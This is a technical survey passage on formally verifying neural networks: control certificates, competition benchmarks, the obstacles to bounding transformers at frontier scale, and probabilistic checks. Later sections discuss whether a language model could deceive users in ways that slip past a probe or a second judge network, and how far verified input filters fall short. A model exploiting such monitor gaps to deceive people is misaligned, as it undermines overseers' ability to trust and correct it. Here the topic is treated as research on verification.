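In continuous time, the condition concerns V's rate of change, so the verifier also has to bound V's gradient. α,β-CROWN does this by adding the gradient calculation to the graph it analyses. Li and colleagues leave out a small area around the target, where the condition is hard to prove because V and its rate of change are both near zero. The proof then shows that the system enters this area and stays there, but not that it settles exactly on the target.

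Barrier functions prove safety instead of convergence. A barrier function h is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. It must never fall faster than α·h, for some constant α > 0. As the system nears the edge of the safe region, h and its permitted rate of fall both approach zero, so the system cannot cross.

A counterexample to a certificate is a state where the function V or h fails its condition. The system may still be safe there, and another choice of V or h might work. A failed certificate therefore leaves the system's safety undecided, even when the verifier is complete.

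The certificate can also be a logical proof instead of a network. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from a rule that limits the actions allowed in each state, together with a proof that any controller obeying the rule stays safe for unlimited time. The proof uses a logic designed for systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion. The verifier then only has to check that the network obeys the rule, without analysing the system it controls again. On a network for vertical collision avoidance, this method found an unsafe advisory. After advising the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the network advised a descent at the same rate. Earlier work had proved such a network safe in some special cases and unsafe in others.

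### Certificates in VNN-COMP

Two benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026 test certificates. The Lyapunov benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, involves a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions and a network with 275 parameters and six inputs. In each of its 80 problems, a tool must determine whether the Lyapunov condition holds in a ring of states where the Lyapunov function V lies between two values. The average time limit was under half a minute. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 12. No other tool proved any, even though the network is so small.

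The second benchmark, cersyve, has 12 networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Each network combines a safety certificate, a controller and a plant. The verifier must prove, for every state in a bounded state space, that the certificate excludes all states that break the safety constraint and that the system never leaves the states the certificate marks as safe. Three tools solved all 12 problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples. Each control task comes with one certificate from before fine-tuning and one from after, so the even split is consistent with fine-tuning having repaired every certificate.

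These properties are much stronger than robustness around one image, because they cover a whole region of states and, if the conditions hold throughout that region, unlimited time. But the networks are thousands of times smaller than the largest image classifiers in the same competition.

### What the proofs assume about the world

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) argues that verification must include the aircraft dynamics to guarantee safety. It reports proofs for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. The result of a verification that includes the dynamics can depend on them as much as on the network.

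VerticalCAS shows this in the ARCH-COMP results. One case starts with the aircraft about 130 feet above the intruder and descending at 22.5 feet per second. The pilot may respond to each advisory with any of several accelerations. If the pilot always chooses the middle one, the aircraft stays more than 100 feet from the intruder's altitude. If the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closest, it doesn't. The tools checked only these two fixed strategies, although the full specification covers every combination of choices. (The benchmark ends at least 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, so a violation is not itself a near collision.)

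Different models of time can lead to different verdicts on the same property. Three tools proved the single-pendulum property for a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds while the pendulum moves continuously. immrax modeled the controller as updating continuously and found a violation. Akinwande and colleagues assumed that the pendulum's rate of motion stays constant between updates, and also found that the property fails.

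| Guarantee | Model of the plant | Sensors | Disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most ARCH-COMP proofs | The given equations are exact | The controller receives the exact state | None, except a tiny error in the unicycle's acceleration |
| VerticalCAS in ARCH-COMP | The intruder keeps a constant course | Exact | The pilot follows one of two fixed strategies |
| Lyapunov benchmark | A small ReLU network imitates the quadrotor | Exact | None |

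The Lyapunov benchmark uses a neural network to approximate the usual quadrotor equations, so a proof applies to the equations themselves only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

Defenders of these methods can reply that the assumptions are explicit, so engineers can test them separately. Russell and colleagues described theorems of this form in 2015. In the two-neuron example, suppose that each step also pushes the system away from the target by up to v. The general condition given by Li and colleagues then requires v to be at most κ times the size of the region, or 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. An engineer can measure the pushes without knowing anything about the network. If they exceed 0.045, the guarantee no longer applies. For example, two pushes of 0.1 can take the system from 0.9 to beyond 1, where the network's output is negative and drives it further away.

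The reply is convincing when the assumption is a number someone can measure, such as a maximum gust or sensor error. A verifier can treat such a quantity as an extra input with its own range, though this makes the problem harder. The reply is weaker for an assumption like "the intruder flies straight", because the other pilot may decide to turn.

### Cameras

All of these controllers receive a few numbers, such as positions and speeds. Verifying a controller that uses a camera is much harder, because the proof must relate the state of the world to the picture the network receives. Suppose an aircraft taxis two metres left of the centre line. The input region should contain every picture its camera could take from there, but nobody has a formula for that set. A box around one picture includes versions with random pixel noise that no camera would produce, but excludes the same view with a shadow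 across the tarmac.

Some VNN-COMP benchmarks replace the camera with a generative network, like the image generators in the previous section. The LinearizeNN benchmark does this for a taxiing aircraft. Its generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. A second network, the controller, then steers the aircraft using the generated image. Together the two networks have 203,000 parameters.

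The property requires the steering output to stay close to a given linear function within each small region of inputs. A closed-loop analysis could then use these linear functions, with a margin for error, in place of the image network. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, proving the property in 59 and finding a counterexample in the other.

Having only four inputs makes the problems easier, but the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce. They cover a wet runway or a dirty lens only if some setting of the two numbers for the surroundings produces it. Comparing generated pictures with real ones can expose some gaps but can't rule out others.

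## How far the tools are from frontier-scale models

The most capable AI systems, often called frontier models, are mostly language models, which predict what comes next in a text. They use the transformer architecture, which differs in important ways from the ReLU networks that most verifiers handle well. In 2026 researchers applied verifiers to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, but much of this work covers only one layer or part of one.

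### What a transformer adds

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its layers then update these lists. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a token take in information from other tokens. Attention computes three vectors for each token, a query q, a key k and a value v. The score between tokens i and j is

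sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d,

where d is the length of the query. A function called softmax turns token i's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by dividing each exp(sᵢⱼ) by the sum of all of them. Token i then receives the weighted sum of the values v. Each layer has several of these attention units, called heads, followed by an ordinary feedforward network.

In a ReLU network, each layer multiplies uncertain values by constant weights, which causes no error in a linear bound. In attention, the query and the key both depend on the input, so the score contains products of two uncertain quantities. The softmax weights then multiply the values, which are also uncertain. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) notes that such products are hard to write as a convex optimisation problem.

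Verifiers usually put flat surfaces above and below a product. If a lies between a₁ and a₂, and b lies between b₁ and b₂, then:

- ab ≥ b₁a + a₁b − a₁b₁
- ab ≥ b₂a + a₂b − a₂b₂
- ab ≤ b₂a + a₁b − a₁b₂
- ab ≤ b₁a + a₂b − a₂b₁

Each inequality comes from multiplying two quantities that cannot be negative. For example, (a − a₁)(b₂ − b) ≥ 0 gives the third.

Suppose a = x and b = 1 − x, for x between 0 and 1. The product is at most 0.25, reached at x = ½. The two upper limits become ab ≤ x and ab ≤ 1 − x. Either one alone allows a product of 1, and their average gives 0.5, twice the true maximum. If the verifier splits the range of x at ½ and recomputes the limits, it gets an upper limit of exactly 0.25 on both halves.

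The error grows quickly with the uncertainty. If a and b can each move up or down by r, the upper limits together exceed the true product by up to r². In GPT-2 small, each attention score adds up 64 products and divides by 8. With r = 0.1, the upper bound on a score can be too high by 0.08. With r = 1, it can be too high by 8. Softmax then takes the exponential of the score, which turns an error of 8 into a factor of about 3,000.

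Softmax also causes error if the verifier ignores that the attention weights add up to 1. Suppose a token attends to two others, whose scores are s and 0, with s between −1 and 1. Each weight is then between 0.27 and 0.73. If both tokens have a value of 1, the output is always 1, but interval arithmetic gives a range from 0.54 to 1.46.

Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. If the verifier cannot rule out a standard deviation close to zero, its bound on the result becomes very large.

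These errors compound as the network gets deeper, because loose bounds from one layer become wide ranges for the products in the next. Longer texts also make the problem larger. In a language model like GPT-2, each token attends to itself and all earlier tokens, so a text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 attention scores per head, or about 72 million across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Changing one word can affect the values computed for every later token after a single layer.

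*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) notes that interval bounds on attention have first-order error, so halving the size of a small input region roughly halves the error. It also notes that nobody has established how fast the error shrinks for the linear and zonotope methods that verifiers use on transformers.

Completeness is also harder to achieve because products and exponentials are still curved after any number of splits. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) avoids part of this problem by studying transformers that replace softmax with sparsemax, a similar but piecewise-linear function. It expresses the search for the smallest harmful input change as a mixed-integer program with products of variables. A solver can in principle find the exact answer, but in practice only for small networks.

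### From sentence classifiers to vision transformers

The first verifiers for transformers worked on small networks that classify sentences as positive or negative. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), Shi, Zhang and colleagues derived linear bounds for each step of attention, including the products and the softmax. To bound a later layer, their method works backwards only to the nearest attention layer, then uses bounds already computed in a forward pass to go directly to the input. This saves a lot of computation, although a full backward pass could give tighter bounds.

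In 2021 the tool DeepT used zonotopes instead, with an added constraint that the softmax weights sum to 1. On average, it proved radii 28 times larger than the best earlier method could. It also proved that some classifiers keep their answer on long texts when an attacker may replace every word with a synonym. Checking each combination of synonyms individually would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer.

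Later work improved particular steps. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function* derives tighter bounds for softmax than the earlier linear ones. These bounds let a verifier prove more properties of both digit classifiers with attention and a sentence classifier. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) proves that a one-layer GPT-style model, in which tokens attend only to earlier ones, is equivalent to a recurrent network, which reads the tokens one at a time and carries a summary forward. Methods for verifying recurrent networks can therefore apply to the transformer, but the proof covers only one-layer models.

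The competition has included vision transformers since 2023. These networks cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, deliberately made its two networks small:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 59.78% | 62.21% |

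The networks have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classify CIFAR-10 photographs. The team replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. After training, batch normalisation only multiplies each value by one constant and adds another, so it causes no error. Each colour value may change by at most 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

The benchmark has 200 problems, each with a 100-second limit. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20, according to Ladner and colleagues. The proposers had removed the images that basic bound propagation could verify easily, so these counts understate what the tools could do on an ordinary sample of images. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, but these remain in doubt for the reasons given earlier. It took about a second on each problem, including many on which α,β-CROWN ran out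 of time. Even without ACT's result, the tools can clearly handle attention, but in networks so small that a text model of that size could do very little.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, over 1,600 times as many as the larger vision transformer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies claims about what individual attention heads do. Researchers usually establish these claims by examining single inputs. The paper tries to prove that the claims also hold for every embedding within a small radius of those inputs.

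The method uses polynomial zonotopes, which can represent products of uncertain quantities more precisely than ordinary zonotopes. A direct version would need about 590,000 terms for each attention score in GPT-2 small. The method avoids storing these terms by computing the bounds directly from the score's formula, which takes about one second per sample.

Ordinary linear bounds deteriorated quickly in these results. In GPT-2's second layer, at a radius of 0.001, the new method proved one of the tested properties in 47.9% of 480 cases, while CROWN proved it in one case (0.2%). CROWN had done better than interval arithmetic on smaller models, but it did worse in GPT-2's first layer.

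The paper also checks whether the whole network's next-token prediction stays the same under perturbations of tiny radius. In one setting, attacks changed the prediction for two of the samples that had passed this check. A sound proof rules out any such change within its region, so these whole-network results are weaker evidence than the word "certified" suggests.

Other groups use different kinds of bounds. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the tool CORA to language models, enclosing the output of each layer in a zonotope. The paper notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) aims to tighten the bounds and find the largest radius at which a transformer stays robust. If the embeddings of a word's synonyms all lie within that radius, the proof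 covers replacing the word with any of them.

Duong, Le and Nguyen (2026), who develop NeuralSAT, have published a paper on a method called ZonoGPT, subtitled *Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models*. An abstract domain, such as intervals or zonotopes, represents sets of values so that a verifier can pass them through a network. The resulting bounds alone do not make a verifier complete.

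Most of these results concern small changes to an embedding and a property of one head or one prediction. In a conversation, a language model makes thousands of predictions, and each adds a token to the next input. The model therefore runs in a loop, like the controllers in the previous section, and a proof about one step does not cover the whole conversation.

### The arithmetic of scale

The leading companies do not publish the sizes of their best models, but the developers of open-weight models do. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has one trillion parameters. In this mixture-of-experts model, most of the parameters belong to many small feedforward networks called experts. Each token uses only a few experts, so about 32 billion parameters are active per token.

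| Network | Parameters | Kimi K2's total is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Larger vision transformer in the competition | 76,000 | 13 million |
| Larger CIFAR-100 residual network | 3.8 million | 260,000 |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 8,000 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 7,000 |

These ratios are only a rough guide to difficulty, as the VGG-16 results showed. A proof that covers changes to only the last word of a prompt could be far easier than one that covers changes to every word, because the earlier tokens would stay constant.

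A better comparison estimates the computation for one pass of each method. Suppose that the input is a text of 1,000 tokens. Running Kimi K2 on it takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or

2 × 32 billion × 1,000 ≈ 6 × 10¹³ operations.

Interval arithmetic needs about twice as many operations. A data-centre graphics processor can realistically perform on the order of 10¹⁵ operations per second, so this takes a fraction of a second if the model is already in memory.

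CROWN takes far longer, because it makes a separate backward pass for the input to every nonlinear operation. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, and in each of them a token uses about 18,000 feedforward neurons. For 1,000 tokens, this adds up to 1.1 billion neurons. The 64 heads in each layer add another 2 billion attention scores. If each backward pass takes about as much computation as running the model once, the total is

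3 billion × 6 × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10²³ operations.

One CROWN pass for one property on one text would take a single processor about six years, or a thousand processors a little over two days. This is roughly a fifteenth of the computation Moonshot needed to pretrain the model on 15.5 trillion tokens, so a large company could run one pass. But branch and bound can require hundreds of thousands of bound calculations for a single hard property.

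Memory is a more immediate obstacle. Kimi K2's parameters alone take up about a terabyte at 8 bits each, but the largest graphics card in the competition has 24 gigabytes. The coefficients that relate one layer's neurons to the hidden values of an earlier layer would fill about 530 terabytes for the 1,000-token text, so a verifier would have to process them in small batches.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, identify GPU memory as the practical limit on verification. Standard implementations of CROWN and α-CROWN keep all the weights and relaxation coefficients on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split these matrices across several GPUs by adapting two techniques used to train large models. This reduces the memory each GPU needs but does not tighten the bounds.

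Mixture-of-experts models add a further difficulty. In almost every layer, Kimi K2 routes each token to eight of 384 experts. If the bounds are too loose to determine which eight, the verifier has to allow for several combinations, and the output can jump when the combination changes.

The estimate suggests that there is enough computing power to run a simple verifier on a very large model, but the bounds would almost certainly be useless. On GPT-2, CROWN's bounds were already too loose for nearly every case in the second layer, and Kimi K2 has 61 layers.

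### Properties that nobody can write down

Even if a future verifier could handle a model of any size, someone would still have to specify the property to check. Robustness to changes in wording is easy to specify, because the input region contains the embeddings of the permitted words and the constraint is that the model's answer stays the same. But there is no agreed way to state "the model does not deceive its users" formally in terms of inputs and outputs.

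Requiring every statement in the output to be true would not rule out deception, because a model can mislead people with carefully chosen true statements. It would also forbid repeating a common mistake, which is not deception, and it would need a formal definition of truth for ordinary language.

Another attempt would compare the model's output with what the model internally represents as true. A verifier can easily include constraints on hidden neurons, but someone would first have to identify the neurons that encode these representations, usually by training a small classifier, called a probe, to read them. The proof would then be about the probe's output. If the probe is wrong on some inputs, the property could hold even though the model deceives people on those inputs.

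A developer could also train a second network to judge whether an answer is deceptive, join it to the model, and use the verifier to prove that the second network's score never rises above a threshold. This is a valid formal property, and the competition already treats pairs of networks this way. But the proof would only guarantee that the score stays within the threshold, and the model could still give deceptive answers that the second network fails to detect.

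The input region is hard to define too. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵²⁰⁴ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. A verifier would normally cover them with a continuous region of embeddings, but nearly all points in that region correspond to no text. A property could hold for every text and still fail at one of these points.

Some useful properties of language models are much easier to state. A developer might want to prove that a model never reveals a particular password, or that it refuses a certain request in every wording on a list. An ordinary program could enforce the first property by searching each answer for the password before the user sees it. Proving either property would fall far short of proving that the model is honest or safe in general.

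### Verifying a small filter

One response to both problems is to leave the large model unverified and prove properties of a small network that screens its inputs. The competition's safeNLP benchmark takes this approach with two classifiers of about 4,000 parameters each. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. The proposers mention that EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when asked.

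Its proposers took each sentence and generated variants with the same meaning. They changed characters or words in some and used the language model Vicuna to rephrase others. A separate network, Sentence-BERT, turned each variant into an embedding. The region for a problem is the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains all the variants, and the property requires the classifier to recognise every point in the box as the same kind of question.

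α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662, so these filters fail on most of their own specifications, even though the proposers had trained them to resist attacks within these regions. The verifiers did their job well here, and a developer could use the counterexamples to improve the training.

It is less clear what the 418 proofs show about real questions. The box contains many points that no sentence produces, so some of the 662 failures may never occur in practice. The box may also leave out a wording that nobody generated. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024), which describes the method behind the benchmark, calls this mismatch between geometric regions and the meanings of sentences the embedding gap. The proofs also take as given the output of Sentence-BERT, a much larger network that nobody has verified.

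A verified filter would still be useful as one layer of protection, since it is small enough to verify again after every update. But it can only detect the kinds of request its developers anticipated, and it gives no guarantee about how the large model will respond to requests the filter lets through.

### Proving parts and combining them

Engineers use assume-guarantee reasoning to verify large systems by proving properties of the components and combining them. The NeuralSAT project's tool CoVeNN applies this method to neural networks, with assumptions about the values that pass from one piece of the network to the next.

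Cutting a network makes each problem smaller, but the assumption has to keep the facts that the proof depends on. In the two-neuron example, suppose one piece computes h₁ and h₂ and the other computes h₁ − 2h₂. If the assumption is only that h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, the second piece can output 1 and the proof fails. If the assumption also includes h₁ − 2h₂ ≤ ½, the proof succeeds at once, but the hard part is now finding this inequality.

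For GPT-2 small and a text of 1,000 tokens, an assumption about what one layer passes to the next would have to describe 768,000 numbers and the relationships between them. Programmers design the interface between two software modules and document what each may expect of the other, but the interface between two layers comes from training, and nobody documents what it means.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* shows what a proof about one component looks like. It computes bounds on a single weighted sum of one attention head's outputs when each token is either fixed or free to vary within a ball or a box. To use this in a proof about the next word, a verifier would need similar bounds for all the other heads and for the feedforward networks between them. It would also have to show that each token's ball or box contains every value the earlier layers can produce for that token.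 CoVeNN's results are a good reason to pursue this approach, but they don't show that useful assumptions of manageable size exist for a large transformer.

### Using an understanding of the network

Verifiers normally work without an explanation of how a network solves its task. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find such explanations in the weights, and these could make proofs much shorter. Jason Gross and others tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest number in a short list, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

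The obvious proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists of four numbers, each chosen from 64 values. A shorter proof can use the fact that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. It only has to check these two steps and bound everything else the network does.

Gross and his colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network. The main obstacle was what they call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never accounts for all of the weights, so the proof has to use a worst-case bound for the rest at every step. The resulting errors are manageable in a small network but would build up in a deep one, as they do in bound propagation.

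*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes the idea further by changing the network. It identifies the part of GPT-2 that performs a particular task (a circuit) and replaces it with a program that a solver can check. It also builds on earlier work that removed layer normalisation from GPT-2 by further training. It makes the same kind of change to attention, replacing softmax with sparsemax, and measures how much this helps verification.

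This avoids several of the difficulties with transformers, but the proof applies to the modified circuit, so developers who deploy the original network also need evidence that the two behave alike. A circuit for one task also accounts for only a small part of what a language model does. The approach looks most promising for a narrow property that depends on a mechanism researchers already understand well, and "does not deceive" is not yet such a property.

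### Settling for probabilities

Random testing gives a much weaker guarantee than verification, but it works for networks of any size because the calculation doesn't depend on the architecture or the number of parameters. If a network fails on a random input with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. About 4,600 tests without a failure therefore give 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

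Kaulen and colleagues report that the verifier NNV uses a related method called conformal prediction. It runs the network on random inputs from the region and uses the results to construct a set of outputs that has at least a chosen probability of containing the output for a new random input. NNV's developers say that this scales better to large networks and inputs than their star sets do.

Such a guarantee can be true even when a counterexample is easy to find. In the two-neuron example, the property f(x) ≤ 0.4999 fails only when x is within 0.0001 of ½. A random input has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing there, so 4,600 tests would probably all pass. The conclusion that fewer than 0.1% of inputs fail would be correct, but an attacker using gradient ascent on f would find a failure in a few steps.

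The guarantee also depends on the test inputs coming from the same distribution as the real ones, but people constantly find new ways to use language models, and some deliberately search for failures. Even if the distributions matched, a failure rate of 0.1% would allow a million failures in a billion requests. That rate may be acceptable for spelling mistakes but not for instructions on making a weapon.

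*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) uses probability differently. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a starting text leads to a tree of continuations with known probabilities. PCTL is a logic for statements about such trees, such as "with probability at least 0.95, the next ten tokens contain no words from a list of offensive words."

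The tree of continuations grows quickly, so the method follows only a limited number of the most likely tokens at each step. Even with five choices per step, ten steps still give almost ten million continuations. The method can be applied to much larger language models than bound propagation can handle, and its result is exact for the reduced tree. But the result covers only one starting text and leaves out the less likely continuations.

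### Why proofs about software have advanced faster

Machine-checked proofs about ordinary software have recently become much easier to produce. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic (2026) reports that its language model Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. One property is that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

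These proofs concern code that people wrote, with variables and functions that have a purpose. The programming language and the machine also define precisely what counts as a memory error. Someone who wants to prove that a language model is honest has neither a readable program nor a precise definition of honesty.

AI systems may still help verify neural networks, as they did when Claude Code wrote most of Vibecheck. They could search for better assumptions between layers, or for explanations that shorten a proof, and a small checker could reject any mistakes. But complexity theory suggests that some true properties of networks have no short proof for an AI system to find.

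They could also verify the ordinary software around a language model, such as the code that passes each request through a filter or limits which files the model can open. Such a proof would not depend on the model's weights, so it would hold whatever text the model produced.
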